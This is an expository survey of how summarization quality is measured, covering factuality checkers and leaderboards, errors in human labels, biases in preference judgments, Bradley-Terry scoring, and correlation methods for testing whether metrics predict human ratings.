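A checker's instructions need to say how to treat true statements that the source doesn't support. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, define two rules for comparing an answer with a reference text R:

- Under the faithfulness rule, an answer fails if it contains any claim that R does not imply.
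- Under the factual-correctness rule, it fails only if R contradicts a claim or if a specific claim is untrue.

A correct answer with a true extra detail fails the first rule and passes the second. Valjakka and colleagues had people label 900 answers to short questions under the second rule, then had language models judge the same answers under different instructions. For most combinations of judge and answering model, judges given instructions based on the first rule agreed less with the human labels and raised more false alarms. The researchers accept that the first rule, faithfulness, is often the right target for summaries, where the source is supposed to be the evidence.

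Language models can also make the opposite mistake and accept a claim because it matches what they learned in training. Ramprasad and Wallace tested this with Wikipedia articles that had been altered to contain false facts. GPT-4o-mini should have scored summaries that matched the altered article higher, but in about 3% of cases it preferred the true but unsupported summary. With unaltered articles, it preferred the unsupported summary in 0.2% of cases. The mistake was rare, but it could matter when a medical trial has a surprising result, because a checker might accept a summary that reports the expected result instead.

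Overstated conclusions are also hard to catch, because they often get the direction of a finding right. Wallace's slides in *Evaluating AI systems* show two summaries of research on magnesium sulphate, a drug for preventing seizures in pregnancy. One says the drug may reduce eclampsia in women with mild to moderate disease. The other says it more than halves the risk and probably reduces maternal death. A program that extracts the direction of the effect labels both as a "significant decrease", with about 90% confidence, so it would count them as agreeing. But the summaries differ in how much certainty they express, which women they cover and whether they say the drug reduces deaths.

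### The best checkers of 2026

The main public comparison of checkers is LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, which tests how well they classify claims as supported or unsupported by a document. It uses balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. Random guessing would score 50%.

Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report in *GauntletScore* that the best published average in mid-November 2026 was 79.5%. Their own system, which combines three models, also scored 79.5% on the full test of 29,320 claims. They own the company that sells it, but they released its verdict on every claim so others can check the score. A general-purpose language model that judged each claim once did about as well, scoring 79.6% on a sample where the combined system scored 80.0%.

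Scores differ widely between types of text, which the averages don't show. On news summaries from CNN, the six leading published systems scored only 64% to 68%. GauntletScore reached 76%, partly because it checked summaries one sentence at a time. However, this part of the test has just 57 unsupported claims, of which GauntletScore detected 33 and one of its component models, used alone, detected 21. On ExpertQA, a set of answers to questions from specialists, all the leading systems scored about 60%.

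Checkers with similar average scores can also make different mistakes. Across the whole test, the same component model accepted 89% of supported claims and caught 67% of unsupported ones, while GauntletScore accepted 82% and caught 77%. A hospital might prefer GauntletScore because it is stricter, though staff would have to deal with more false alarms.

Checkers like these also affect how people compare language models. Hobbs and Hinson cite an October 2026 leaderboard from the company Vectara, which uses an automatic checker to estimate how often models add unsupported content to summaries. The rates for the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI ranged from 6.5% to 19.2%, while GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, had a rate of 5.6%. The newer models may add more unsupported content. They may also paraphrase more, which would raise their rates if the checker favors copied wording.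 The rates alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

### Errors in the human labels

All these tests treat human labels as correct, but people overlook errors too. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, examined four collections of summaries that people had labeled as faithful or unfaithful. Under the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. The researchers had five language models judge each sentence, then combined the verdicts both by this rule and by averaging. Averaging matched the human labels better for all five models in two collections, and for three of the five in the other two.

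An annotator checked 78 sentences that all five models had rejected in summaries people had labeled faithful, and found that 61 were unsupported. People therefore seem to accept some summaries that are mostly right. A checker that passes a summary with a single error could match their labels better than one that rejects it. But this explains little of the poor performance on CNN summaries, because all five models rejected the same sentence in only about 2% of those that people had labeled faithful.

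Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, found further signs of faulty labels in the *SummEval* news summaries. GPT-5 Mini agreed with 88.7% of the labels, but a program that called every summary consistent would agree with 81.6%. In a sample of 63 cases where GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash both disagreed with the label, two reviewers sided with the models 55 times. The reviewers had co-written the paper and had seen the models' explanations, which may have swayed them.

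## How preferences are collected and what sways them

People's preferences contain errors, just as their factuality labels do. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 65,000 comparisons between short summaries of Reddit posts. They trained their judges carefully and dismissed the worst performers. Even so, two judges who saw the same pair chose the same summary only 72% of the time, when random choices would agree 50% of the time. A coverage score that matched 70% of one judge's choices would therefore predict them about as well as a second judge would.

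The researchers themselves agreed on only about 65% of the hardest pairs, but about 95% of the pairs they had discussed. Some of the disagreement therefore probably came from details one person had missed, though discussion can also pressure people to agree.

### Who judges and what they see

Many studies collect preferences from crowd workers hired online. Others use votes from an arena, a public website where visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and pick the answer they prefer. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's arena, warns that some voters may not read both answers carefully and may judge by length, tone or formatting. A faster model may also win votes regardless of what it writes.

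Arenas can reduce some of these effects. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an arena for questions about scientific literature whose first judges were 102 researchers, removes bold text and bullet points from answers so that formatting can't influence the vote. Formatting may sway people less than it sways language models. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people compared 30 pairs of answers with identical content and chose the formatted version 57% of the time, which could easily be chance. Four of the five language models in the same test chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

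Some studies have judges read the summary before the source. In *SEAHORSE* (2023), annotators answered the first three questions about a summary, including whether it repeated itself, before they could see the article. They then checked whether the article supported the summary and whether the summary captured the article's main ideas. Stiennon and colleagues had judges write down what they took each summary to mean before reading the post, because a summary can seem clearer to someone who already knows what the post says.

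Some studies give judges a reference summary instead of the source to save reading time. This can change the scores. Dai and colleagues cite a 2024 finding that annotators rated a summary lower when they saw it next to a reference, even when the reference was false.

The preferences judges report also depend partly on the instructions they receive. Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI told their judges to consider six qualities, giving more weight to those listed first: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. Because clarity ranked above accuracy, a judge following these instructions could reasonably choose a clear summary with a small mistake.

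Readers can also favor different summaries on different questions. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers from several scientific fields compared summaries with versions simplified by a language model. They favored the simplified version for understanding in 73 of 92 judgments and for simplicity in 70. On naturalness, they chose "no difference" in 42. The model had replaced terms such as "latent variables" with everyday phrases, which made the summaries somewhat less precise, so readers might well have favored the originals if asked about precision.

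### From choices to scores

Researchers often convert pairwise choices into a score for each system with the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. It gives every system a positive number p, its strength. The probability that a judge chooses system A over system B is

P(A beats B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B).

Suppose doctors compare two systems on 100 trials. They choose A's summary 60 times and B's 20 times, and call the other 20 pairs a tie. Without the ties, A wins 60 of 80 comparisons, or 75%, so A is three times as strong as B. Many papers use the logarithm of strength, β, and write the same formula as

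P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B)).

Here the difference between β_A and β_B is ln 3, or about 1.10.

With only two systems, the model adds nothing to the win rate, but it becomes useful when there are too many systems to compare every pair directly. If B is twice as strong as a third system, C, then A is six times as strong as C, and the model predicts that A would win 6/7 (86%) of their comparisons, even if no doctor ever compared them directly.

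The basic model does not allow for ties. Zhao and colleagues count half of them as wins for each side, which in the example would lower A's win rate to 70% and the difference in β to 0.85. *Tied Pools and Drawn Games* (2025) cites extensions of the model from 1967 and 1970 that do allow for ties. Some researchers forbid ties, which forces judges with no preference to choose a summary anyway.

A tie doesn't necessarily mean two answers are equally good. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) examined three sets of arena votes, in which 30% to 40% of comparisons ended in a tie. Ties were more common for very easy questions and questions with an objective answer. Ignoring ties when updating the models' ratings made predictions of later votes 1% to 3% more accurate. In *SciArena*, where researchers ask about scientific literature, only about 8% of votes were ties, and another 3% were for "both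 bad".

The model also assigns each system a single strength for all readers. Suppose family doctors choose B's summaries over A's 80% of the time, while an equal number of guideline writers choose A's 80% of the time. Each system wins 50% of the pooled comparisons, so both get the same strength, even though each group has a clear favorite.

Researchers can add terms for style to the formula. If z is the difference in length between two answers, the exponent becomes −(β_A − β_B + γz), and γ estimates how much length sways the vote when the systems' strengths are equal. This helps show whether a system wins because its answers are longer. But longer summaries often contain more, so adjusting for length can also remove some of the credit for coverage.

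### Ratings that follow length

In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, which introduced atomic content units, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues also tested how much the method of collecting judgments matters. Crowd workers judged summaries of 100 news articles by 12 systems that are now old. They gave each summary three ratings from 1 to 5, for how much they liked it without seeing the article, how well it covered the article's important content, and how closely it matched the reference. The researchers then averaged the ratings for each system and compared them with its coverage score, in the version that penalizes length.

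| Correlation across the 12 systems | Ratings with the article | Ratings without the article |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings without the article | 0.926 | – |
| Length of the summaries | 0.875 | 0.833 |
| Similarity to the reference, as rated | −0.247 | −0.061 |
| Length-normalized coverage | −0.093 | 0.048 |

The workers were supposed to judge how well the summaries covered the article, but seeing it hardly changed how the systems compared. They also agreed poorly with one another, with an alpha of 0.22 when they saw the article. In a smaller check on four workers, each worker's ratings with the article correlated at 0.40 with their own ratings without it, but at only 0.19 with other workers' ratings of the same summaries. This suggests that workers relied on general tastes they already had.

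The correlation of −0.093 may understate how much coverage mattered. The length penalty is meant to stop coverage from rising with length, so ratings that closely follow length are unlikely to follow normalized coverage. Without the penalty, longer summaries tended to cover more (the correlation between length and unadjusted coverage is about 0.76 across the published averages for the 12 systems), so the workers may have rewarded coverage, length or both.

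The results of a second test are harder to explain by length. The test included GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, and used coverage without the length penalty.

| Source of the summaries | Rating with the article | Rating without the article | Coverage | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.76 | 3.72 | 0.268 | 69.5 |
| BART | 3.52 | 3.58 | 0.367 | 69.5 |
| BRIO | 3.49 | 3.51 | 0.429 | 66.4 |
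| T0 | 3.24 | 3.33 | 0.295 | 61.6 |
| Human reference | 2.94 | 2.85 | – | 54.9 |

GPT-3's summaries had the lowest coverage and the highest rating, and they were no longer than BART's. But coverage here measures agreement with a news site's bullet points, which the workers liked least of all. Unlike GPT-3, BART and BRIO were trained on similar bullet points. GPT-3's summaries may have included other content that the workers considered just as important.

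More recent results show that readers sometimes prefer human summaries, even when they are shorter. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues had crowd workers compare human summaries with those of five models from 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The workers rated informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness separately. In overall quality, they ranked the human summary above a given model's 66% to 90% of the time. They found GPT's and Claude's summaries more coherent on average, but the human summaries more informative and faithful. The human summaries also condensed their sources more, so the workers weren't simply choosing the longest text.

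Two changes could explain the difference from the earlier result. The 2026 workers had to consider content and faithfulness separately, which may have affected their overall rankings. The human summaries also came from other collections, such as science news and European Union law, and may have been better than bullet points.

Length seems to matter little to researchers as well. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analyzed 12,249 votes from *SciArena* in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*. Longer answers were slightly less likely to win, but the difference could be due to chance. The analysis held constant how much content was unique to each answer. Unique content did help an answer win, so without that adjustment, length might have appeared to help.

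### Coverage, purpose and accuracy

Stiennon and colleagues also had judges rate individual summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. Averaged by model, coverage ratings correlated strongly with overall quality for both Reddit posts and news articles. Coherence was high for every model, so it could hardly explain the differences between them. This is evidence that coverage, as rated by people, matters to readers. However, the same judges gave both ratings, and someone who likes a summary may rate it higher on everything.

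Judges can prefer a summary with better coverage to a more accurate one, as one of the Reddit comparisons shows. A woman planning her wedding wrote that she was nervous about shopping for a dress without her mother, who had left when she was 14. She also worried about offending her future mother-in-law and about organizing her bridesmaids. One summary mentioned the dresses and the bridesmaids, but wrongly reported that she had doubts about trying on dresses. The other said only that she expected to cry and offend her mother-in-law, which was accurate but missed most of the story. Four judges chose the first summary and three chose the second. The researchers picked this example because it was difficult, so it doesn't show how often judges choose coverage over accuracy.

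In *DecipherPref*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2023) looked for patterns in 5,000 of the Reddit comparisons. They labeled each summary with features such as its length and how many unsupported facts it contained, using GPT-4 for features that required reading. They treated the features as competitors in a Bradley-Terry model. If a judge chose a long, accurate summary over a short one with two unsupported facts, "long" and "no unsupported facts" each recorded a win over "short" and "two unsupported facts". Features that the summaries shared canceled out.

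| Feature of the summary | Strength |
|---|---|
| Same purpose as the post, such as asking for advice | 0.0742 |
| Clear and unambiguous | 0.0591 |
| Reuses a large share of the post's text | 0.0395 |
| No unsupported facts | 0.0377 |
| In the longest quarter | 0.0335 |
| In the shortest quarter | 0.0139 |
| Reuses very little of the post's text | 0.0130 |
| Many facts unrelated to the main point | 0.0100 |
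| Many unsupported facts | 0.0067 |

The formula predicts that judges would prefer a summary with no unsupported facts to one with many 85% of the time, and a summary from the longest quarter to one from the shortest 71% of the time. Judges disliked summaries that were too short, off topic or contained made-up information. Having no unsupported facts was only the seventh most favored feature, while having many was the least favored. Readers may expect accuracy and react mainly when it is clearly missing.

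These strengths don't isolate the effect of each feature, because a short summary usually also leaves out content, and the method credits every feature of the winning summary, whether or not it affected the choice. In a check of 50 summaries, GPT-4 was right about unsupported facts 89% of the time. The results also varied with the type of text. For news articles, judges favored longer summaries more strongly, and off-topic facts had little effect.

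### Confident and simple writing

Style can influence how accurate a text seems. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), crowd workers judged news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from several models. One group rated overall quality, and another marked ten types of error. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most, while factual errors and contradictions of the source lowered it much less.

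The workers also had trouble judging different faults separately. When the researchers paired an answer with one written for an unrelated request, the workers rightly marked the unrelated answer as irrelevant, but also as less factual. A poor first impression seems to have lowered their ratings of other qualities.

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues told models to write either cautiously or with authority. They checked a sample of the outputs themselves and found that crowd workers had missed factual errors and contradictions of the source, especially in assertive texts. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality ratings (0.68). A confident tone may raise the ratings, but readers may also perceive good answers as more confident. The missed errors do suggest that when raters penalize factual mistakes only lightly, it is partly because they don't notice them.

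Simple writing can also make a text more credible, at least to lay readers. Markowitz (2024), in *From complexity to clarity*, compared short explanations that scientists wrote of their own papers with simpler ones that GPT-4 wrote from the abstracts. In an experiment with 274 people and five papers, readers of the simpler versions rated the scientist as more credible (4.72 against 4.47 on a seven-point scale) and more trustworthy (4.70 against 4.42), but slightly less intelligent. With 250 people and 20 papers, the differences in credibility and trust were smaller and could have been due to chance.

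Markowitz told participants in the first experiment to judge by how the summary was written and didn't show them the papers, so their ratings don't show whether GPT-4 had described the research correctly. The simpler versions seemed to help people understand what they had read. In the second experiment, participants described the research in their own words, and two language models rated these descriptions as more accurate when participants had read the simpler versions. The difference on a multiple-choice question could have been due to chance.

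How much people like a simple summary also doesn't always match how well they understand it. *ReLay* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Guo and colleagues in which people gave similar ratings to plain-language summaries written by humans and by language models, but understood more from the human-written ones.

### Whether judges could have caught the errors

A judge who can't see the source can penalize an unsupported claim only if it conflicts with something they already know. Nobody who reads only Summary A of the knee trial can tell that the trial had six clinics instead of eight. A physiotherapist might doubt Summary C, which reports that pain was higher after exercise, but they might equally doubt an accurate summary of a trial with a surprising result. These judges may therefore care a great deal about factuality even if their choices have little to do with it.

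Some invented numbers show why choices alone can't settle this. Suppose each pair contains one accurate summary and one with an error. One group of judges notices 10% of the errors. When they notice an error, they choose the accurate summary 90% of the time, and otherwise they choose at random. They will choose the accurate summary in

0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.54

of all pairs. A second group notices every error but cares so little that it also chooses the accurate summary 54% of the time. The results look identical, but helping the first group to spot errors would change its choices, while the second group would carry on as before.

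Judges who have the source sometimes penalize unsupported content. On news articles, Stiennon and colleagues found that judges preferred the article's first three sentences to the human reference. The researchers examined 20 cases in which the reference lost by at least three points out of seven. In 10, the reference contained information that wasn't in the article. But 13 references omitted a key point, so some had both faults, and missing content may have mattered as much as added content.

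But a judge who has the source may not check it. The crowd workers in *Revisiting the Gold Standard* gave the systems much the same ratings with the article as without it. Even people whose only task is to check factuality miss errors. Zhang and colleagues found errors in summaries that such people had labeled faithful.

Links to sources can give even weak answers an advantage. In *Search Arena* (2025), members of the public voted on answers from models that search the web. In a model of the votes, a positive coefficient means that more citations went with more wins. The coefficient was 0.29 for citations that supported the answer's claims and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Citations that contradicted the claims had no clear effect. Voters seem to have rewarded the presence of citations without checking many of them.

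Researchers responded differently in the *SciArena* votes that Hou and colleagues analyzed. An answer was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win when its citation count exceeded its rival's by one standard deviation of the difference between paired answers. An answer with an equivalent lead in the variety of its sources was 1.8 points more likely to win. In a smaller set of 169 comparisons by judges with PhD-level training, answers lost votes when the citations in the text didn't match the reference list. Both groups had access to the cited papers, but a reader can notice a mismatched list without opening any of them. These results show that researchers are more critical of citations than the public is, but not that they check whether the papers support the claims.

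When judges don't have the source, that can explain a weak link between their preferences and factuality scores. Judges who do have it may still miss errors, especially if the source is long. A better test would ask judges to choose a summary, then show them its errors beside the relevant source passages and let them choose again. Judges who switched would have cared about the errors but missed or underestimated them, while those who kept their choice would have had other reasons for it.

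## How to test whether a score predicts preference

Once judges have made their choices, a researcher can calculate how well the scores match them. The result depends on what the judges were asked as well as on the metric. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues compared ROUGE-1 with several human judgments of the same 12 news summarization systems. ROUGE-1's correlation was 0.84 with ratings of similarity to the reference, 0.64 with length-normalized coverage, and −0.21 with ratings of how well each summary captured the article. The choice of judges, systems and correlation formula can matter just as much.

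### Measuring agreement

Suppose each of n systems has a metric score x and an overall rating z from doctors. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the two follow a straight line:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(z − z̄) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(z − z̄)²),

where x̄ and z̄ are the averages. Spearman's correlation, ρ, is Pearson's correlation calculated on ranks instead of scores, so only the order matters. If no two systems tie, it simplifies to

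ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a system's two ranks.

Kendall's τ compares the systems two at a time. If the metric and the doctors agree on the better system in P pairs and disagree in Q pairs, then

τ = (P − Q) / (P + Q).

*Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) gives a common version for data with ties, which replaces the denominator with √((P + Q + T)(P + Q + U)). T is the number of pairs tied only on the metric, and U is the number tied only on the human ratings.

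Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that the metric orders correctly, P / (P + Q). Without ties, τ is twice the accuracy minus 1, so a τ of 0.6 means the metric orders 80% of pairs correctly. Accuracy suits preference data because each choice is a comparison between two summaries, but it treats a 51% win rate and a 95% win rate as the same result. Soft pairwise accuracy also accounts for the strength of the statistical evidence for each difference. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), it was an official measure in the 2024 and 2025 editions of WMT, a yearly competition for translation metrics.

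### Ranking systems and ranking summaries

A researcher can average the scores before or after calculating the correlation. System-level correlation averages first. If C is any of the correlations above, and J systems have each summarized the same N sources, then

r_system = C((x̄_1, …, x̄_J), (z̄_1, …, z̄_J)),

where x̄_1 and z̄_1 are the first system's average score and rating over all the sources. Summary-level correlation compares the J summaries of each source i, then averages the N results:

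r_summary = (1/N) × Σ C((x_i1, …, x_iJ), (z_i1, …, z_iJ)).

The two can be very different. In this invented example, three systems summarize three medical trials. Each cell gives a coverage score out of 100, followed by a doctor's overall rating out of 10.

| | System D | System E | System F | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial 1 | 80 / 5 | 60 / 6 | 40 / 7 | −1 |
| Trial 2 | 50 / 9 | 55 / 6 | 60 / 3 | −1 |
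| Trial 3 | 65 / 7 | 62 / 6 | 50 / 5 | 1 |
| Average over the trials | 65 / 7 | 59 / 6 | 50 / 5 | 1 |

The metric ranks the systems exactly as the doctor does, so the system-level τ is 1. But it reverses the doctor's order of the summaries in the first two trials, so the summary-level τ is −0.33 and the pairwise accuracy for summaries is 3/9, or 33%. In trial 1, the metric scores D far above F, while the doctor rates F slightly above D. In trial 2, the metric scores F slightly above D, while the doctor rates D far above F. The large differences outweigh the small ones in the averages, so the metric and the doctor both place D above F overall.

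A hospital could rely on this metric to choose which system to buy. But a program that used it to pick the best of three summaries would pick the doctor's least favorite in two of the three trials.

Real metrics show a similar gap. Liu and colleagues also tested eight systems that summarize chat conversations. ROUGE-2 ranked the systems in the same order as human coverage scores did (τ = 1.00), but its average τ for summaries of the same conversation was only 0.40. Similarly, Upadhyay and colleagues found that when programs judged search results, their scores followed manual ones closely across systems but less closely on individual questions. Averaging each system's scores helps partly because random errors cancel out.

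Some researchers instead pool all the summaries and calculate a single correlation. In the example, Pearson's correlation for the nine summaries is −0.37. Pooling can also make a metric look better than it is. If some trials are easier to summarize, their summaries may all get higher scores and ratings. The pooled correlation would then be positive even if the metric couldn't distinguish a good summary from a bad one of the same trial.

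Papers use these names inconsistently. *Direct-Scoring NLG Evaluators Can Use Pairwise Comparisons Too* (2025) uses "summary-level" for the pooled version and "sample-level" for what is called summary-level here.

How scores are grouped seems to matter more than the choice between Pearson, Spearman and Kendall. In *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024) ranked 32 metrics in 12 ways, and the rankings differed most when the grouping changed. They also split each dataset in half at random and checked whether both halves ranked the metrics similarly. The pooled Pearson correlation gave the most consistent rankings, with an average τ of 0.77 between halves, compared with 0.49 for the system-level Spearman correlation. But a pooled correlation could be consistent and still reward metrics for giving higher scores to summaries of easy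 sources.

### Noisy judges

Random errors make a correlation look weaker than it is. Reliability is the share of the variation in a set of scores that reflects real differences instead of random error. If the errors in the two sets are independent, then

r_observed = r_true × √(reliability of x × reliability of z).

If a metric has a reliability of 0.5 and the ratings have a reliability of 0.4, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.27. A researcher might conclude that doctors hardly care about coverage, when the measurements were just unreliable. But noise only pulls correlations toward zero, so it can't explain why experts would consistently prefer summaries with lower scores.

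Averaging ratings from more judges makes them more reliable. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), individual human ratings of a model's interpretations had reliabilities of only 0.49 to 0.55, but the averaged ratings had acceptable reliability. If one judge has a reliability of R, the average of k similar judges has a reliability of kR / (1 + (k − 1)R). If four doctors each had a reliability of 0.4, their average would have a reliability of 0.73, and the score's observed correlation with their judgments would rise from 0.27 to 0.36.

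Even a perfect metric would correlate only weakly with very noisy ratings. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compares language-model judges with workers' ratings averaged by occupation. Those averages had an estimated reliability of just 0.093. Under the usual assumptions, an error-free judge would therefore correlate with them at only about √0.093 ≈ 0.30. According to the paper, this isn't a strict ceiling, partly because the reliability estimate is uncertain.

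Researchers can also reverse the formula and divide the observed correlation by √(reliability of x × reliability of z), as *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) does. That paper also reports the observed correlations, which is wise because the corrected values are sensitive to the reliability estimates. An observed correlation of 0.27 becomes 0.60 if the product of the two reliabilities is 0.2, but 0.85 if it is 0.1.

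The formula doesn't account for biases that judges share. If every judge favors long summaries, their ratings can be highly reliable even if they barely reflect content. Results also depend on which human ratings serve as the standard. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) replaced WMT's original human ratings of translations with scores based on experts' annotations of errors, and the ranking of metrics changed completely. Almost all the metrics agreed with the experts better than the original human ratings did.

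### Similar systems

Bad systems are easy to rank last, so including them can make a metric look better than it would be in practice.

Deutsch and colleagues tested this on two collections of news summaries, from 16 and 25 systems. Across all pairs of systems, ROUGE-1 had a τ of 0.45 with human judgments in the first collection and 0.73 in the second. For pairs whose ROUGE-1 scores differed by less than half a point, τ fell to 0.08 and 0.00, which is little better than guessing. Recent papers on news summarization had reported an average improvement of half a point. BERTScore's τ in the first collection fell from 0.77 across all pairs to 0.42 for the closest fifth.

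Liu and colleagues found the same problem with newer systems. They sorted the 66 pairs of their 12 news systems into six equal groups by how far apart their human coverage scores were. In the closest group, ROUGE-1 had a τ of 0.09, meaning that it ranked 6 of the 11 pairs correctly. In the four most distant groups, it ranked every pair correctly (a τ of 1.00). A GPT-4 judge did no better than ROUGE-1 on the closest pairs.

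The coverage scores in the closest group differed by less than one point out of 100, so the human ranking of those pairs may also be wrong. Deutsch and colleagues estimated that if people judged a different random set of about 100 articles, the new ranking of systems would agree with the old one at a τ of 0.80 to 0.85. Their estimates for metrics were also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for ROUGE-2 in the first collection of −0.09 to 0.84. Scoring each system on all 11,490 articles, instead of only the 100 that people had judged, made the intervals 51% narrower on average in the first collection and 16% narrower in the second.

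Tests of preference have the same problem, because coverage can seem not to matter when all the summaries cover nearly everything important.

### One unusual system

A single very bad or very good system can create a strong correlation on its own. In this invented example, the metric doesn't usefully separate the first four systems, but it gives the terrible fifth system a low score.

| System | Metric score | Doctors' rating |
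|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 6 |
| 2 | 61 | 8 |
| 3 | 62 | 5 |
| 4 | 63 | 7 |
| 5 | 30 | 1 |

For the first four systems, the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations are all exactly 0. Adding the fifth raises them to 0.91, 0.50 and 0.40, respectively. Spearman's and Kendall's rise less because they depend only on the systems' ranks, not on how far behind the fifth system is.

*Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) describes this problem in tests of translation metrics and recalculates the correlations without outlying systems. Removing outliers doesn't always lower the correlation, and it raised most metrics' correlations for translations from Gujarati to English. In *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (2025), a study of Indian languages, removing outliers lowered most metrics' correlations with ratings of translations but raised a few.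 Reporting results both with and without the outliers is therefore safer.

### Length as a third factor

A metric can also match human judgments because both depend on something else, such as length. In the published averages for the 12 news systems, ROUGE-1 recall put 59 of the 66 pairs of systems in the same order as the human coverage scores. Ranking the systems by word count matched 54 pairs, and BERTScore matched 50. Longer summaries tend to contain more, so word count has some value as a predictor here, but ROUGE-1's result is less impressive by comparison.

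One way to adjust for length, L, is a partial correlation, which estimates the correlation between x and z if length stayed the same:

r_partial = (r_xz − r_xL × r_zL) / √((1 − r_xL²)(1 − r_zL²)).

If a metric and preference correlate at 0.5, and each correlates at 0.7 with length, their partial correlation controlling for length is only 0.02, so almost all of the apparent agreement would come from length.

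Length can also hide a connection, as it may have done in the crowd workers' ratings of the same 12 systems. The correlation between those ratings and length-normalized coverage was −0.09, but the partial correlation controlling for length was 0.36. With only 12 systems, this could easily be chance.

### How many summaries are enough

A study that is too small can also miss a real difference. Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect a difference that exists, and researchers usually aim for at least 0.80. Liu and colleagues estimated power by drawing many random samples from their human coverage scores and counting how often a significance test found a difference between two systems.

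With 50 to 100 articles, a typical number for human evaluations, statistical power reached 0.80 only when the systems' ROUGE-1 recall differed by more than 5 points. For differences of 1 to 2 points, power was about 0.20 with 100 articles and 0.50 with 500. In a survey of 55 summarization papers from 2022, Liu and colleagues found that none of the 39 with a human evaluation reported a power analysis.

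Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024) were more optimistic in *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?* Hired annotators ranked summaries by GPT-4, FlanT5 and StableLM for 100 articles from each of three news collections. The researchers then drew 1,000 smaller samples to see whether the favorite would change. It never changed in samples of 50 articles, but it did in a few samples of 25, including some for the closest comparison in one collection, in which StableLM beat FlanT5 54% of the time.

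The two results are less contradictory than they seem. Shaib and colleagues compared three very different models and asked only which was ahead, without a significance test, whereas Liu and colleagues compared systems that were often nearly equal and required a significant difference. In the same collection, annotators preferred GPT-4 to FlanT5 79% of the time. With one independent choice per article and no ties, a study would need fewer than 30 articles to detect a preference that strong with a power of 0.80, but about 1,200 to detect a 54% preference.

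The stability of the 54% result at 50 articles is still surprising. If readers in general chose StableLM 54% of the time, about a quarter of random samples of 50 would favor FlanT5. Fifty articles are probably enough to choose between models when one is clearly better, but not when they are close.

Even when we know which model people prefer, a metric may not predict that preference. Shaib and colleagues asked annotators four questions: which summary they preferred overall, which they preferred for monitoring world events, which best captured the main details, and which had the fewest unnecessary details. Asking these questions about three pairs of models on three collections gave 36 comparisons.

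| Method | Comparisons where it agreed with people on the better model |
|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 78% |
| GPT-4, given the annotators' instructions | 78% |
| BERTScore | 56% |
| G-Eval, which prompts a language model for scores | 44% |

The results don't support the paper's conclusion that all four methods beat chance, because 44% is below the 50% expected from guessing, and 56% of 36 comparisons is too close to 50% to be convincing. The comparisons also overlap, because the annotators answered all four questions about the same articles.

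Which model won depended heavily on the question annotators were asked. StableLM beat GPT-4 only 21% of the time overall, but won a clear majority when annotators chose the summary that best captured the main details. A metric that always favors the same model can't predict the answers to both questions. The annotators weren't described as experts in the articles' subjects, so specialists might answer differently.

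### The same metric on different texts

As with coverage, a metric that matches human ratings of factuality on news may fail on other texts. The table shows Kendall's τ between metric scores and those ratings for four of the seven datasets in *LLM-ReSum*.

| Method | News | Scientific papers | Government reports | Patents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC (trained version) | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
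| BERTScore | 0.53 | 0.52 | −0.46 | 0.40 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| BLEU, a word-overlap metric from translation | −0.21 | −0.61 | 0.33 | −0.80 |
| Majority vote of three language models | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.60 |

No method does well on every kind of document. The language models were best on news but did worse than SummaC on scientific papers, which averaged about 27,000 words. ROUGE-1 looks best on patents, perhaps because exact terminology matters there, as the paper suggests.

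Some of this variation is probably chance. The papers and the reports each had summaries from 12 systems, and with so few, a τ beyond ±0.45 would occur about one time in 20 even if the metric and the ratings were unrelated. Of the table's results for reports and patents, only BERTScore's −0.46 is statistically significant. So few systems summarized patents that even a τ of 0.80 could be chance.

The paper also doesn't state whether it computes correlations across systems or across individual summaries, and it appears to mix the two. Two of its other datasets each contain news summaries from a single system, so the correlations there must be across individual summaries. SummaC's results on those datasets, 0.37 and 0.48, aren't directly comparable with its 0.65 in the table.

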